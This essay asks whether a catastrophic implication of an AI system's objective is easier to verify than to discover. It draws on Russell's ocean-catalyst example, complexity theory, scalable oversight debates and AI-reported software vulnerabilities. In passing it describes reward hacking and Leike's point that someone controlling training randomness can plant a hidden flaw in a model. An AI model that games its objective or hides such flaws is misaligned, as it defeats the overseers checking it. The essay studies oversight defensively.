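# Is a dangerous implication of an AI's goal easier to check than to find?

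## Finding and checking the dangerous implications of an objective

An AI system's objective is what the system is trying to bring about. Its designers may state it in words or as a scoring function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the system can look for outcomes with high numbers. An objective's implications are the consequences that would follow if a capable system pursued it, whether or not anyone intended them. Most are harmless, but a few could be catastrophic, and these may not be apparent from the objective's wording.

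Much AI safety research concerns systems that conceal their objectives, but a system that reports its objective truthfully can also be dangerous. The people responsible for it may approve its objective without realising that the most effective way to achieve it would kill a large part of humanity. One remedy is to have a second AI, the finder, search for dangerous implications of the objective and report them. A checker, who may be a person or a team, with or without AI help, must then decide whether each report is right. A checker who could repeat the search from scratch would hardly need the finder, so the arrangement makes sense only if judging a report takes less effort, or less ability, than producing it.

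Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, thinks objectives usually have bad hidden implications. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) describes a "standard model" of AI in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. This works well on a simulated Go board. In the real world, he argues, people are very unlikely to specify what they want completely and correctly, and the omissions become more dangerous as machines become more capable. He concludes that a highly competent machine with an incomplete objective could cause a catastrophe without being malicious or conscious.

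Russell sees a mild version already at work in social media. Danny Fortson's interview with him for the Times of London reports that the systems that choose what people see in their feeds serve to maximise revenue, which mostly means clicks on advertisements. That objective was never much of a secret, but on Russell's account, people missed that a system could also raise its score by nudging users' preferences until their behaviour became easier to predict.

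### The parts of a danger claim

Russell gives a more drastic example in the same interview. People ask a very capable AI to reverse ocean acidification (Fortson's wording), the fall in seawater pH caused by absorbed carbon dioxide. The AI develops a catalyst for an "incredibly rapid chemical reaction between ocean and atmosphere", and the pH recovers. But the reaction also uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere, "leaving us to asphyxiate slowly and painfully".

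A finder that reported this would be making a danger claim: a report that an objective has a catastrophic implication, together with the plan and the causal steps that lead there. For the ocean case the parts are roughly these:

- The objective is to return the pH of the oceans to its earlier level.
- The plan is to develop the catalyst and release it at sea.
- The causal steps are that the catalyst works on the scale of an ocean, that the reaction raises the pH, that the same reaction draws oxygen out of the air, that nothing halts it in time, and that people cannot live on the oxygen left.
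- The catastrophe is mass death by asphyxiation.

The plan has to score well on the objective. If the catalyst used up the oxygen but left the sea as acidic as before, a system seeking high scores would have no reason to use it.

Once the claim is split into steps, a checker can test each step against a world model, a description of how actions lead to outcomes. The model might be a simulation, a set of equations or what a competent chemist knows. Russell's last step, that people would asphyxiate, looks wrong on even a rough test. With a quarter of the oxygen gone, a breath at sea level would contain about as much oxygen as a breath at 2,400 metres does today, and several million people live higher than that in Bogotá. Most of humanity would not asphyxiate, although the highest towns might become uninhabitable. A finder could repair the claim by showing that the reaction would use up much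 more than a quarter of the oxygen. The catalyst step is harder to check because Russell, who is only giving an illustration, doesn't specify the reactants or quantities, and a checker would need both to calculate anything.

### Four questions about one claim

Arguments over stories of this kind tend to go in circles because people are answering different questions. One question is whether the implication is real, meaning that if a system carried out the plan, the stated steps would follow and end in the stated catastrophe. The answer depends on chemistry and physiology, not on what anyone intends or whether the plan is probable. This question is the main subject here because there is little point in estimating the odds of a disaster that could not happen.

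The likelihood of the disaster depends on what other ways the system has to meet its objective. It could also raise the sea's pH by adding alkaline minerals, and if that were easier than inventing a catalyst, the atmosphere would be safe. A checker may confirm that the catalyst would be lethal without knowing whether one capable system in ten would choose it or one in ten million.

The best-known objection to Russell concerns whether this particular system would pursue the plan, which depends on the system's design and character. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), an essay on Russell's Reith Lectures for the BBC, quotes the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who finds such scenarios illogical. He argues that they require people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control "without testing how it works", and an AI clever enough to transmute elements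 that still wreaks havoc through elementary misunderstandings. The charge of misunderstanding seems weak against a system with a fixed objective, which could know that people need oxygen and still pursue the plan because its score depends only on pH. Pinker's point about testing is stronger, but it supports checking danger claims, which is one way to test a system before giving it control. Neither point affects whether the catalyst would strip oxygen from the air.

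The same separation holds for Russell's own remedy, which is to build machines that begin uncertain about what people prefer, learn it from human behaviour and have a reason to let people switch them off. Given the ocean task, such a machine ought to ask before doing anything that affected the atmosphere. The catalyst would be just as dangerous, but much less likely to be released.

A finder may also miss some dangers. The share of real dangers that a finder reports is its recall. Fortson mentions a contest in which an AI and five experienced lawyers looked for loopholes in contracts. The AI found 94% of the offending passages in 26 seconds, and the lawyers found 85% in an average of 92 minutes. Calculating such percentages requires a list of all the passages that should be found. Nobody has such a list for the implications of an objective, and confirming one reported danger tells a checker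 very little about how many others the finder missed.

### Scalable oversight and the assumption beneath it

Iyad Rahwan, who heads the Center for Humans and Machines in Berlin, gave Prospect a more everyday example than Russell's. A machine asked to sell more IVF services might learn to encourage people to put off having children, so that more of them need IVF later. Rahwan thinks it would take a very villainous human to come up with this, and that the people building the system "wouldn't even know". Yet the idea is easy to understand once someone states it. Understanding it doesn't confirm it, since demographers would still have to establish whether advertising can shift the age at which people have children. The generation-verification asymmetry is the difference in effort between producing an answer and confirming a given one.

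Scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people supervise AI work they could not judge unaided, relies on checking being easier than finding. These methods usually involve help from other AI systems. Transformer's early 2026 article *No, alignment isn’t solved* describes the aim as using weaker but aligned models to monitor stronger ones. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. In recursive reward modelling, people train a system by rating its outputs with help from AI assistants, and better assistants let them rate systems that do harder tasks. A finder that submits claims of danger to a human checker is a simple example of scalable oversight. If checkers can tell true claims from false ones, they can also train better finders by rewarding the true ones. Otherwise they will reward whatever sounds convincing.

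Jan Leike, then working on alignment at OpenAI, made the general case for the assumption in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (Leike, 2022). He defends a plan to build an AI that does alignment research while people evaluate its results. He reasons that if evaluation is easier than generation, people with AI assistance have an advantage over an AI generator of similar intelligence and can keep producing training signals for harder and harder tasks. He does not expect this to continue indefinitely, but it has to last long enough for people to supervise a lot of alignment research.

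His evidence comes from many areas. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ, which would make the principle formally true for a large class of problems. A sport is worth watching only if most of the audience can tell who is ahead, but playing it well has to be hard enough for the best players to stand out. Comparing two smartphones is far easier than building a better one. Employers spend much less time judging their staff's work than the staff spend doing it, and if those judgements were uninformative, promotions and dismissals would be close to random.

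In most of these cases, the evaluator can rely on external evidence. The football crowd has a scoreboard, the phone's owner can time the battery, and the employer has months of results. Leike contrasts these with nutritional supplements, whose contents and benefits are hard to measure without laboratory equipment. Buyers can only take them and see how they feel, and poor products often flood the market. A claim that an objective is dangerous seems more like a claim about a supplement than one about a phone, except that the checker cannot try the objective out to see what happens.

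Leike's most instructive example is academic research, which people evaluate even though it has no objective score. He estimates that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews at three hours each take 12 hours, roughly one eightieth of the effort. Leike reports that separate committees agree on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time, and on accepting the most highly rated papers 94% of the time. He calls this agreement incredibly high, and notes that people who rated outputs for OpenAI agreed with one another about 70 to 80% of the time.

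The 77% agreement should be compared with what chance would produce. NeurIPS accepts roughly a quarter of submissions, and two committees that each accepted a quarter at random would agree on about 63% of papers, mostly by rejecting the same ones. The reviewers therefore do better than chance, but only modestly outside the top papers. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, because they can share a blind spot. Leike concedes part of this when he limits his conclusion to the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS and leaves aside whether the papers advance knowledge. For a claim about danger, accuracy is what counts, because a panel could unanimously dismiss a real danger.

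He also gives counterexamples. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a squiggle is your signature. Anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but it is very difficult to tell whether a block of data is an encrypted picture of a dog, and cryptography depends on that difficulty. Checking becomes easy if whoever encrypted the picture also provides the key. How hard a claim is to check can therefore depend on the information provided with it, as well as on its subject.

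Leike also warns that work an adversary has built to mislead may be much harder to evaluate than honest work. For example, he mentions that someone who controls only the randomness during training can plant a hidden flaw in a model, and an evaluator who had never heard of the trick would pass the code. He leaves open how much of evaluation's advantage remains when the evaluator cannot run the code. He also discusses a case from other researchers that is close to a claim about danger. A system predicts biological processes in detail, cannot explain its predictions, and designs a drug. People with similarly capable assistance could not tell whether the drug was safe without human trials, and the trials would miss very slow-acting side effects.

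He proposes discarding work that nobody can evaluate. If an AI writes code that rests on an intuition it cannot support, the assistant points out the missing evidence and people do without the code, which loses some efficiency. This rule is sensible for research and software, where doing without the work is usually the safe choice. When the work is a warning that an objective is dangerous, the safe choice is to heed it, because discarding the warning means going ahead with the objective, and the finder's unsupported intuition may be correct.

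Leike now leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team and has become more optimistic about current models. *Alignment is not solved* (Leike, January 2026) reports large improvements during 2025 on automated audits, in which one AI puts another into a tempting scenario and a third judges how it behaved. These audits can provide evidence about whether a system would pursue a harmful plan, but they help less when the judge does not recognise the plan's harm.

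He wrote in the post that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because they could read and understand what their models produced. Once they no longer could, training would feel like "hill-climbing on an eval that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, similarly told Transformer that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

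Leike's team spent much of 2025 applying scalable oversight to what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, such as exercising research taste, and made little progress. Leike is not sure why, but his best guess is that reasoning doesn't help with the fuzzy tasks for which his team has labels (known right answers), so methods that improve reasoning don't help either. Danger claims would present a different difficulty. Reasoning clearly helps in working out whether a catalyst would strip the air, but nobody has a set of labelled catastrophes with which to train a checker or measure its accuracy.

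## Why a correct claim of danger can be easier to check than to find

A checker with no labelled examples of catastrophes to learn from has to judge a claim of danger by its contents. Complexity theory, which studies how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, explains how the right contents can make a claim far easier to check than to find.

Suppose a university has to fit 40 exams into five time slots so that no student has two exams at once. There are 5⁴⁰ ways to assign the slots, and a computer testing a billion every second would need about 290 billion years to try them all. But a computer can check a finished timetable against every student's list of exams in a fraction of a second. The timetable is a witness, meaning information that comes with a claim and lets a checker confirm it without repeating the search.

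Complexity theorists sort yes-or-no questions by how much computation they require. The class P contains the questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short witness that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does a timetable without clashes exist?" is in NP because the timetable itself is the witness. coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a witness. "Does every possible timetable have a clash?" is in coNP because a single timetable without clashes proves that the answer is no. A "yes" to that question may have no short witness. A question is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in the class, so that a fast method for answering it would yield a fast method for all the others.

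Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk point out in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning* that these classes could equal P, although few people believe they do. If P and NP were equal, finding a timetable would never be vastly harder than checking one. The definitions also concern how the difficulty of the worst cases grows with the size of the problem, so a particular answer may be easy to find, and a check that counts as polynomial may still take a year.

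### The weak claim and the strong claim

Write π for a plan, G(π) for its score on the objective and θ for the score that counts as success. M(π) is the outcome that the world model M predicts for the plan, and C is the set of outcomes that people regard as catastrophic. The weak danger claim is then:

There is a plan π with G(π) ≥ θ and M(π) ∈ C.

A finder can support a claim of danger by handing over the plan π and its causal steps. Starting from the present state of the world, the checker uses M to confirm that each step leads where the finder says it does, then checks the final score and whether the outcome belongs in C. A plan of n steps takes n + 2 checks, whereas a finder with b options at each step faces bⁿ possible plans. The plan and its steps are therefore a witness, provided that n is small and the checker can use M to verify each step quickly.

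A good witness settles the weak claim for as long as people accept M and C. If a step in the witness fails, the checker has refuted only that plan, and another plan may still be catastrophic.

The strong danger claim is that the plan the system would actually choose is catastrophic. For a system that always picks the plan with the highest score, this amounts to:

There is a plan π with M(π) ∈ C, and every plan π′ with M(π′) ∉ C has G(π′) < G(π).

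The strong claim is hard to confirm because it covers every plan. The same witness can establish that π is catastrophic, but no single plan can show that all the harmless ones score lower. One harmless plan with a higher score is enough to refute the claim. In the ocean example, adding alkaline minerals to the water might be such a plan. If the minerals restored the pH exactly as well as the catalyst, the two plans would tie, and the score alone would not determine which one the system chose. So a checker may be able to reject a false strong claim quickly but have no quick way to accept a true one.

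A proof can sometimes cover every alternative at once. In *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) work on software designed to find the lowest-cost plan for a task. A validator can confirm that a plan works by executing it, but the claim that no other plan costs less needs separate support, and they describe work on this as "still in its infancy". Their certificate describes a set of pairs, each consisting of a state and the cost of reaching it. A proof checker then confirms three facts: the starting state at cost zero is in the set, no available action leads out of the set, and the set contains no goal state with a cost lower than the plan's. Together, these facts prove that no plan costs less, without anyone having to list the alternatives. To prove a strong danger claim in this way, a finder would need a complete list of the actions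 open to the system, which exists for a planning puzzle but not for the real world.

Even where such proofs exist, they may not save the checker any work. In *The Refutation Gap*, Pandey (2026) studied electronic circuits built from XOR gates, where a claim that a circuit is the smallest possible has the same form as the strong danger claim. Re-running a 108-gate circuit for part of the AES encryption standard to confirm that it works took 17.5 microseconds. Researchers have since reduced the number of gates for that task to 88. But after 25 years, nobody has published a lower bound specific to the task. A simple counting argument rules out only circuits with fewer than 32 gates, so nobody can say whether 88 is close to the minimum.

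For 121 much smaller circuits, Pandey could establish the minimum size. The counting argument settled ten of them. For the other 111, a solver produced a proof that no smaller circuit exists, and an independent program verified it. Checking typically took 1.9 times as long as solving, and 2.7 times as long for the largest proof, which ran to 301 megabytes. Startup time inflates the ratio for the smallest cases, and this is a single-author preprint whose method became erratic at circuits with ten inputs. The proofs spare people from having to trust the solver, but checking them never took less time than solving.

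### How hard planning is

The weak danger claim is that some sequence of actions leads to a state in which the score is high and the catastrophe has happened. Deciding whether such a sequence exists is a planning problem. Theorists often study planning problems in STRIPS, a simple language in which a state is a list of the conditions that currently hold. Each action has preconditions and makes certain conditions true or false.

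Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, showed that the difficulty of planning depends on what the actions can undo. If actions can only make conditions true, the shortest plan has no more actions than there are conditions, because any action that makes no new condition true can be left out. A plan is therefore short enough to check quickly, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

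If actions can also make conditions false, a plan can use the conditions like the digits of a counter. Fifty conditions allow 2⁵⁰ states, about a million billion, and the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them. Visiting them all at a million steps a second would take 36 years. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in this general case. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. His algorithm searches for a midpoint, a state that can be reached in half the steps and from which the goal can be reached in the other half, and then splits each half in the same way. It stores only one midpoint for each level of splitting, so it needs little memory even when the running time is enormous.

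The result holds even when each action has at most two preconditions and two effects. Helmert and Röger (2025), in *Planning and Optimization*, a university lecture course, show that it also holds with a limit on the plan's total cost, which serves much the same purpose as the threshold θ. *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS_1^1* (Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody knows whether the problem is NP-complete when each action has one precondition and one effect. The answer depends on whether a solvable instance always has a short plan.

 

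Chance makes checking harder even when the plan is short. In an example from Littman and colleagues, digging a moat for a sandcastle works half the time, and building the castle works half the time with a moat but a quarter of the time without one. The plan "dig, dig, build" succeeds with probability 0.4375. This probability is easy to calculate, but each further chance event can double the number of possible histories, and 30 coin tosses have more than a billion outcomes. Deciding whether a sequence of actions succeeds with more than some stated probability is PP-complete. PP is a class of problems that resemble a majority vote over a vast number of possibilities, and it contains both NP and coNP.

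| Kind of plan | Checking a given plan | Deciding whether one exists | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No chance, actions only make conditions true | Polynomial time | NP-complete | Bylander |
| No chance, no limit on length | Polynomial in the plan's length, which may be exponential | PSPACE-complete | Bylander |
| Chance, fixed sequence of limited length | PP-complete | NP^PP-complete | Littman and colleagues |

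In the last row, NP^PP means guessing a plan and then answering a PP question about it. Finding is probably still harder than checking, but checking is no longer fast. In practice, a checker can estimate the odds by simulating the plan many times, and 10,000 runs would give the sandcastle's chances to within about one percentage point. Simulation works less well for rare disasters. If a plan has a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, a checker needs about 100 million runs to see it happen 100 times.

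### The ocean example in numbers

To turn Russell's ocean story into a claim that someone could test, a finder would have to name a reaction. An obvious candidate is the reaction of nitrogen, oxygen and water to form dilute nitric acid, which is so slow that air and sea coexist without trouble. A sufficiently good catalyst would change that:

2N₂ + 5O₂ + 2H₂O → 4HNO₃

A checker can test this with a mass balance, which compares the amounts that go into a reaction with the amounts that come out. The atmosphere holds about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ moles of oxygen. Using up a quarter of it would produce about 7.4 × 10¹⁸ moles of nitric acid, and the oceans can neutralise roughly 3.2 × 10¹⁸ moles. The remaining acid would lower the pH of seawater from about 8.1 to about 2.5, close to that of vinegar, at least until carbonate on the seabed neutralised some of it. The plan was supposed to make the sea less acidic,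 so it fails, and the danger claim is false for this reaction.

The finder might switch to a reaction that produces alkali. One oxygen molecule can yield at most four hydroxide ions, the ions that make water alkaline. The sea has absorbed very roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ moles of carbon dioxide from human activity, and restoring the pH takes about one hydroxide ion per molecule of carbon dioxide. At full yield, that would use up about one ten-thousandth of the atmosphere's oxygen. Using up a quarter of the oxygen would produce more than 2,000 times the alkali required, and the pH would overshoot its target. The finder could reply that a side reaction uses up most of the oxygen and doesn't change the pH, but the finder would then have to name a substance plentiful enough to absorb that much oxygen.

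A chemist with a calculator could do either mass balance in ten minutes, though each tests only one reaction and neither proves that no suitable reaction exists. Searching for a plan can take much longer. If a finder had 1,000 possible actions at each of five steps, it would have 10¹⁵ plans to consider, and at a million plans a second the search would take 32 years.

That comparison overstates the checker's advantage. No competent finder tries every plan, and Russell notes that learning systems already cope with Go despite its 10¹⁷⁰ positions. Russell presumably thought of his catalyst in far less than 32 years. The check was also quick because the claim was wrong, and one failed step is enough to reject a plan. To accept a claim, the chemist would have to confirm every step, including that the catalyst could exist.

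### Halting programs and security flaws

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth disputes the intuition that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one. He argues that people who have thought a lot about P and NP get this intuition from NP problems, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is computer programs that halt, meaning they eventually stop. Such a program is easy to write, but no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

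Verifying is harder than writing in this example because the writer can choose a single, obvious program, whereas the verifier has to handle any program that anyone submits, without an explanation. An explanation would help the verifier, as the key did with Leike's encrypted picture. In a commenter's example, confirming that a large number is the product of two primes is very hard, but it becomes easy if the sender includes the primes.

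Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, objected more generally that if the question is fixed and any valid kind of proof is allowed, checking can't be harder than finding, because a verifier can ignore the proof and run the finder's search. This is correct, but it is little help to a human checker who cannot run that search. The halting example does apply to someone who writes an objective in one sentence and asks a colleague to confirm that it is harmless. It applies much less to a danger claim that comes with a plan and its steps.

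Paul Christiano, who helped to devise debate, answered Wentworth with everyday cases such as reviewing papers and catching fraud. He thought the halting example depended on borderline cases, which a checker can send back. Wentworth replied that the difficulty comes from adversaries and from having to be right about every input. He argued that reviewing is easier than writing only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that hardly anyone would feel competent to review if missing an error meant a death sentence. Christiano answered that by that standard nobody would be competent to write papers either.

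His main reply was that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but "quite easy to verify a correct claim" that it has one. AI systems will help with oversight by making such claims. His reasoning is sound, and it also applies to the weak danger claim. Code is secure only if every attack fails, so one working attack shows that it is insecure, and whoever finds that attack can supply it. He challenged Wentworth to produce a real vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had pointed it out.

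The restriction to correct claims matters because a checker doesn't know beforehand which claims are correct and must also reject persuasive false ones. Another commenter objected that people could fix one reported flaw after another without ever learning that none remained. Easy checking does not solve this problem of recall.

Wentworth replied to the challenge that he would not expect to notice such vulnerabilities even if they were common. People who cannot verify a true claim will probably dismiss it and never learn of their mistake. Suppose checkers have wrongly dismissed ten true claims. If each mistake has a 5% chance of being noticed, there is a 60% chance that none has been, so a record with no known mistakes is very weak evidence that the checkers made none. If each mistake has a 90% chance of being noticed, the chance of such a record is one in ten billion.

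Which figure is closer to the truth depends on the field. Christiano pointed out that in software, someone whose claim is disbelieved can prove it by attacking the system. Researchers can also plant known flaws and count how many correct reports people reject. Christiano had looked at entries to a contest for code with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. Wentworth's other evidence, that juries are unreliable, is weak because, as a commenter observed, jurors may misunderstand or ignore the legal criteria even when they can follow a lawyer's argument.

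Christiano has the stronger argument about software, where people can test a claim they doubt. Claims of danger are harder to check because the finder cannot prove that a plan is dangerous by carrying it out. A checker who wrongly dismisses a warning may therefore learn of the mistake only when the catastrophe happens.

### Whether an action does more good than harm

Two commenters on the forum where Wentworth posted later argued over a broader question, whether it is easy to verify that an action will have net-positive consequences under a given utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome. One thought it clearly wasn't, because a misaligned AI might know something the evaluator doesn't that would make the action's effects very bad. The other thought it was easy in practice, because people are much better at judging outcomes than at bringing them about, and cited the large number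 of critics as evidence.

The number of critics shows that criticism is easy to produce, but not that it is accurate. The sceptic also pointed out that judging an outcome differs from verifying a prediction. An AI could provide a million lines of code and promise that running them would produce a cure for cancer and do nothing bad. People could judge the result afterwards, but they might be unable to confirm the promise beforehand. They discussed demanding a machine-checkable proof of safety, which would be a witness for a claim about everything the code might do.

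Much of the disagreement goes away once the two possible answers are considered separately. To confirm that A is net-positive, a checker has to rule out every harm large enough to outweigh the benefits, whereas a single harm may be enough to confirm that A is net-negative if no benefit could make up for it. Human extinction would qualify on most views. If the harm is moderate, the checker still has to add up everything else that A does. A claim that A is net-negative is therefore easier to check than a claim that it is net-positive, but only when the danger is extreme.

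Some questions about plans fit neither pattern. A commenter on Wentworth's post suggested that checking whether some actions are the first half of a strategy to take over the world may be closer to PSPACE. The actions are dangerous if the strategy can be completed however other people respond, and each response may call for a different continuation. A finder would have to supply a tree of moves and replies, which could be far too large to read.

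### What makes a check cheap

The mass balance took minutes because it involved few steps. To accept a claim, a checker has to confirm every step, so the work grows with the number of steps even if each one is simple. The finder also has to specify the order of the steps. Littman and colleagues show that, when the world is small enough to list every state, a computer can evaluate a fixed sequence in polynomial time. Judging a plan by the worst order its steps allow is coNP-complete. A claim that leaves the order open can therefore take much more computation to check than one that specifies it.

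The calculation also relied on facts that anyone can look up, such as how much oxygen the atmosphere holds and how much acid the sea can neutralise. When a step depends on a measurement that doesn't exist, such as the properties of a catalyst nobody has made, somebody has to do the experiment, and the check may then take as much work as the original research.

The finder and the checker must also agree on a world model. Pandey's project once built the wrong matrix for a cipher called CLEFIA. The matrix was the specification that the circuit had to meet, so a proof that the circuit matched it could not reveal that the matrix was wrong. The mistake was discovered because the circuit's gate count, 134, differed from a published figure of 121. Similarly, a danger claim can be wrong even if every step follows from the world model, because the model itself may be inaccurate.

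Finally, people have to agree on what belongs in C. If the ocean plan only emptied the highest towns, some would call that a catastrophe and others a more ordinary disaster. Similarly, people who agreed about how Rahwan's IVF machine would affect births could still disagree about whether a lower birth rate was catastrophic or even bad. More evidence about the consequences would not settle these disagreements. Almost everyone would agree that the death of most of humanity belongs in C, so a claim that a goal leads to that outcome at least avoids this dispute.

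## Evidence from software flaws, scoring exploits and AI-written critiques

Nobody has a collection of claims of catastrophic harm already known to be true or false, so nobody can measure how well people judge such claims. But AI systems already make many smaller claims of harm, and people have to decide which are right. An AI may report a security flaw in a program, a way to cheat a scoring function, a mistake in a summary or a harm that a new product could do. People check some of these claims much better than others, and the main reason seems to be that they can sometimes run a program or an exploit and see what it does, but otherwise have to judge an argument by reading it.

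### Software flaws found by AI

curl is a tool and code library for transferring data over networks, with an estimated thirty billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote about the AI security reports it received throughout 2025 and 2026. In *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025), he estimated that about a fifth of the reports from the first half of 2025 were "AI slop", worthless text that an AI had dressed up as a security report. Only about 5% of all reports described genuine vulnerabilities. Each report took up three or four people for between 30 minutes and three hours each, so a worthless one could cost 12 hours of work. Some of those people had only three hours a week to give to curl.

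The reports improved abruptly in the spring of 2026. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) puts the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15 or 16% by April, slightly above its level before AI, even though almost every reporter now used AI and reports were arriving twice as fast as in 2025. Better models probably explain much of the change. The project had also stopped paying rewards for reports in February, which may have discouraged careless reporters.

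Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had a similar problem. Its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes early experiments in which models of the GPT-4 generation read high-risk code and listed suspected flaws. Too many of these were false for Mozilla to use the method at scale. In its newer system, a model that suspects a flaw writes a test case that should trigger it, runs the test and drops the suspicion if nothing happens. In a single release of Firefox, Mozilla fixed 271 security bugs found by Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and rated 180 of them high severity.

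The test case is a witness for the flaw, because an engineer can run it and watch the browser fail without retracing the model's search. Mozilla credits both better models and better methods, and it gives no rate of false reports, so how much the test cases alone contributed is uncertain. But the older models' reports of possible flaws were impractical because people had to check each one by reading.

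Anthropic had worked with Mozilla on Firefox earlier in 2026, using a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. The model reported its first flaw after twenty minutes. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed it, and by the time they submitted their report, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the program. Mozilla then asked Anthropic to send everything in bulk without confirming each finding first. The Firefox team said it trusted the reports because they included minimal test cases, detailed demonstrations and proposed fixes.

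None of these accounts shows how much time a working demonstration saves, because none compares the same work with and without one. Stenberg's experience suggests that a demonstration does save time, but only on part of the job. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems often supplied good demonstrations with their reports to curl, a task that had once been a complicated part of the reporter's work. Yet in *The pressure* (Stenberg, 2026), written that May, he described spending almost all his days on reports that arrived more than once a day. After verifying a claim, he still has to assess its importance, write a fix, identify the change that introduced the bug, write a public advisory and correspond with the reporter.

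For any single flaw, checking a report still looks far easier for a person than finding the flaw unaided. Two of the bugs that Mozilla made public had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years, despite expert review and automated testing. People now spend longer checking and repairing the flaws AI finds than AI spends finding them, but this need not count against the generation-verification asymmetry, because a model can search thousands of files at once, far more than the number of reports Stenberg can work on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report on a scheme to find flaws in important software, concludes that progress is now limited by verifying, disclosing and fixing flaws rather than by finding them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. A finder of dangerous implications could overwhelm its checkers in the same way, even if every claim it made were easier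 to check than to find.

### Real flaws and disputed dangers

A test case shows that a program misbehaves, but people still have to judge how serious the misbehaviour is. AI systems have been much less reliable at judging severity.

| AI reports | Real problems of some kind | Upheld as security flaws, or at the claimed severity | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 "confirmed" vulnerabilities in curl, May 2026 | 2 | 1 | Stenberg |
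| 1,752 flaws in open-source software that the model rated high or critical, May 2026 | 1,587 (90.6%) | 1,094 (62.4%) | Anthropic |
| 45 claimed vulnerabilities in curl, November 2026 | 41 (91.1%) | 5 (11.1%) | Stenberg |

The curl security team took several hours to assess the five claims from May described in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026). The AI had labelled all five "confirmed". Three concerned shortcomings that curl's documentation already described, and the team decided that a fourth was "just a bug". The fifth was a genuine vulnerability of low severity.

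*All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the running page of his blog, covers the 45 claims from November. They came from an Anthropic scanning service, with reproducers, which are small programs that trigger the reported problem. Maintainers agreed that 41 of the claims described real problems but thought only five of those were vulnerabilities. Three other claims were not bugs. The last recommended replacing correct code with a version that would have introduced the vulnerability the report warned about. The project had recently raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities, and more of the 41 might have qualified under its old rules.

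Stenberg finds that AI systems often construct strange sequences of commands that produce something unexpected but that hardly anyone would ever use. A reproducer proves that the problem is real, but it is very unlikely to arise. A claim about danger can likewise be true but unimportant because the danger is unlikely to arise. For example, a claim about a lethal catalyst would be unimportant if every system preferred to add minerals to the sea.

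Anthropic's figures are much higher than curl's. On a public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 37,966 candidate flaws up to 2 November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 94.2% of those they reviewed. But Anthropic counts a finding as valid if the bug is real, even if someone else had already reported it or the maintainers are unlikely to fix it. By a similar definition, curl's rate is 91% (41 out of 45), so the two sources report roughly similar rates of real bugs but different rates of dangerous ones. The firms had reviewed only a sixth of Anthropic's candidates, and Anthropic gives priority to those that seem most severe, so the 94.2% rate may not hold for the rest.

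The security company VulnCheck doubted an earlier rate of 91.4% because Anthropic's public ledger contained more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones. Duplicates do not count against the rate, since two people can report the same real flaw, but withdrawn findings might. The security expert Bruce Schneier objects, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, that Anthropic withholds the details and that almost none of the flaws had been patched. Anthropic had already explained, in the progress report he was commenting on, that publishing details before a fix is in wide use would put people at risk. It does publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, so that outsiders can later confirm that nobody has altered it. Fingerprints would also be useful for danger claims too hazardous to publish in detail, although they show only that a claim has not changed, not that it is true.

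Proving that a flaw is dangerous costs far more than proving it exists. Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to turn the Firefox flaws it had reported into working attacks. Claude made several hundred attempts, at a cost of about $4,000, and succeeded in two cases, both in a test version of the browser without some of its usual protections. Mozilla generally doesn't try to build such attacks. It assumes that someone who tried hard enough could exploit certain kinds of crash, so it rates them as severe and fixes them. This reduces the risk of dismissing a real danger and leaves more time for finding and fixing other flaws.

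A similar rule would reject any objective for which the finder has a high-scoring plan that, for example, noticeably changes the composition of the atmosphere. A checker could apply the rule without first establishing how many people would die. The drawback is that rejecting a harmless objective could mean giving up a cure or a cleaner ocean, whereas fixing a harmless bug wastes a few hours.

### Exploits in scoring functions and benchmarks

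A scoring function written as code is the most explicit form of an objective. An exploit is a plan that scores highly without achieving what the people who wrote the function wanted. AI researchers call the use of such plans reward hacking. Of the cases that have been measured, exploits are the most similar to dangerous implications, because in both, someone states an objective, a plan satisfies it as stated, and the result surprises that person. Most software flaws, by contrast, are mistakes in how a program carries out its purpose, and they would still be mistakes if no system were pursuing any objective.

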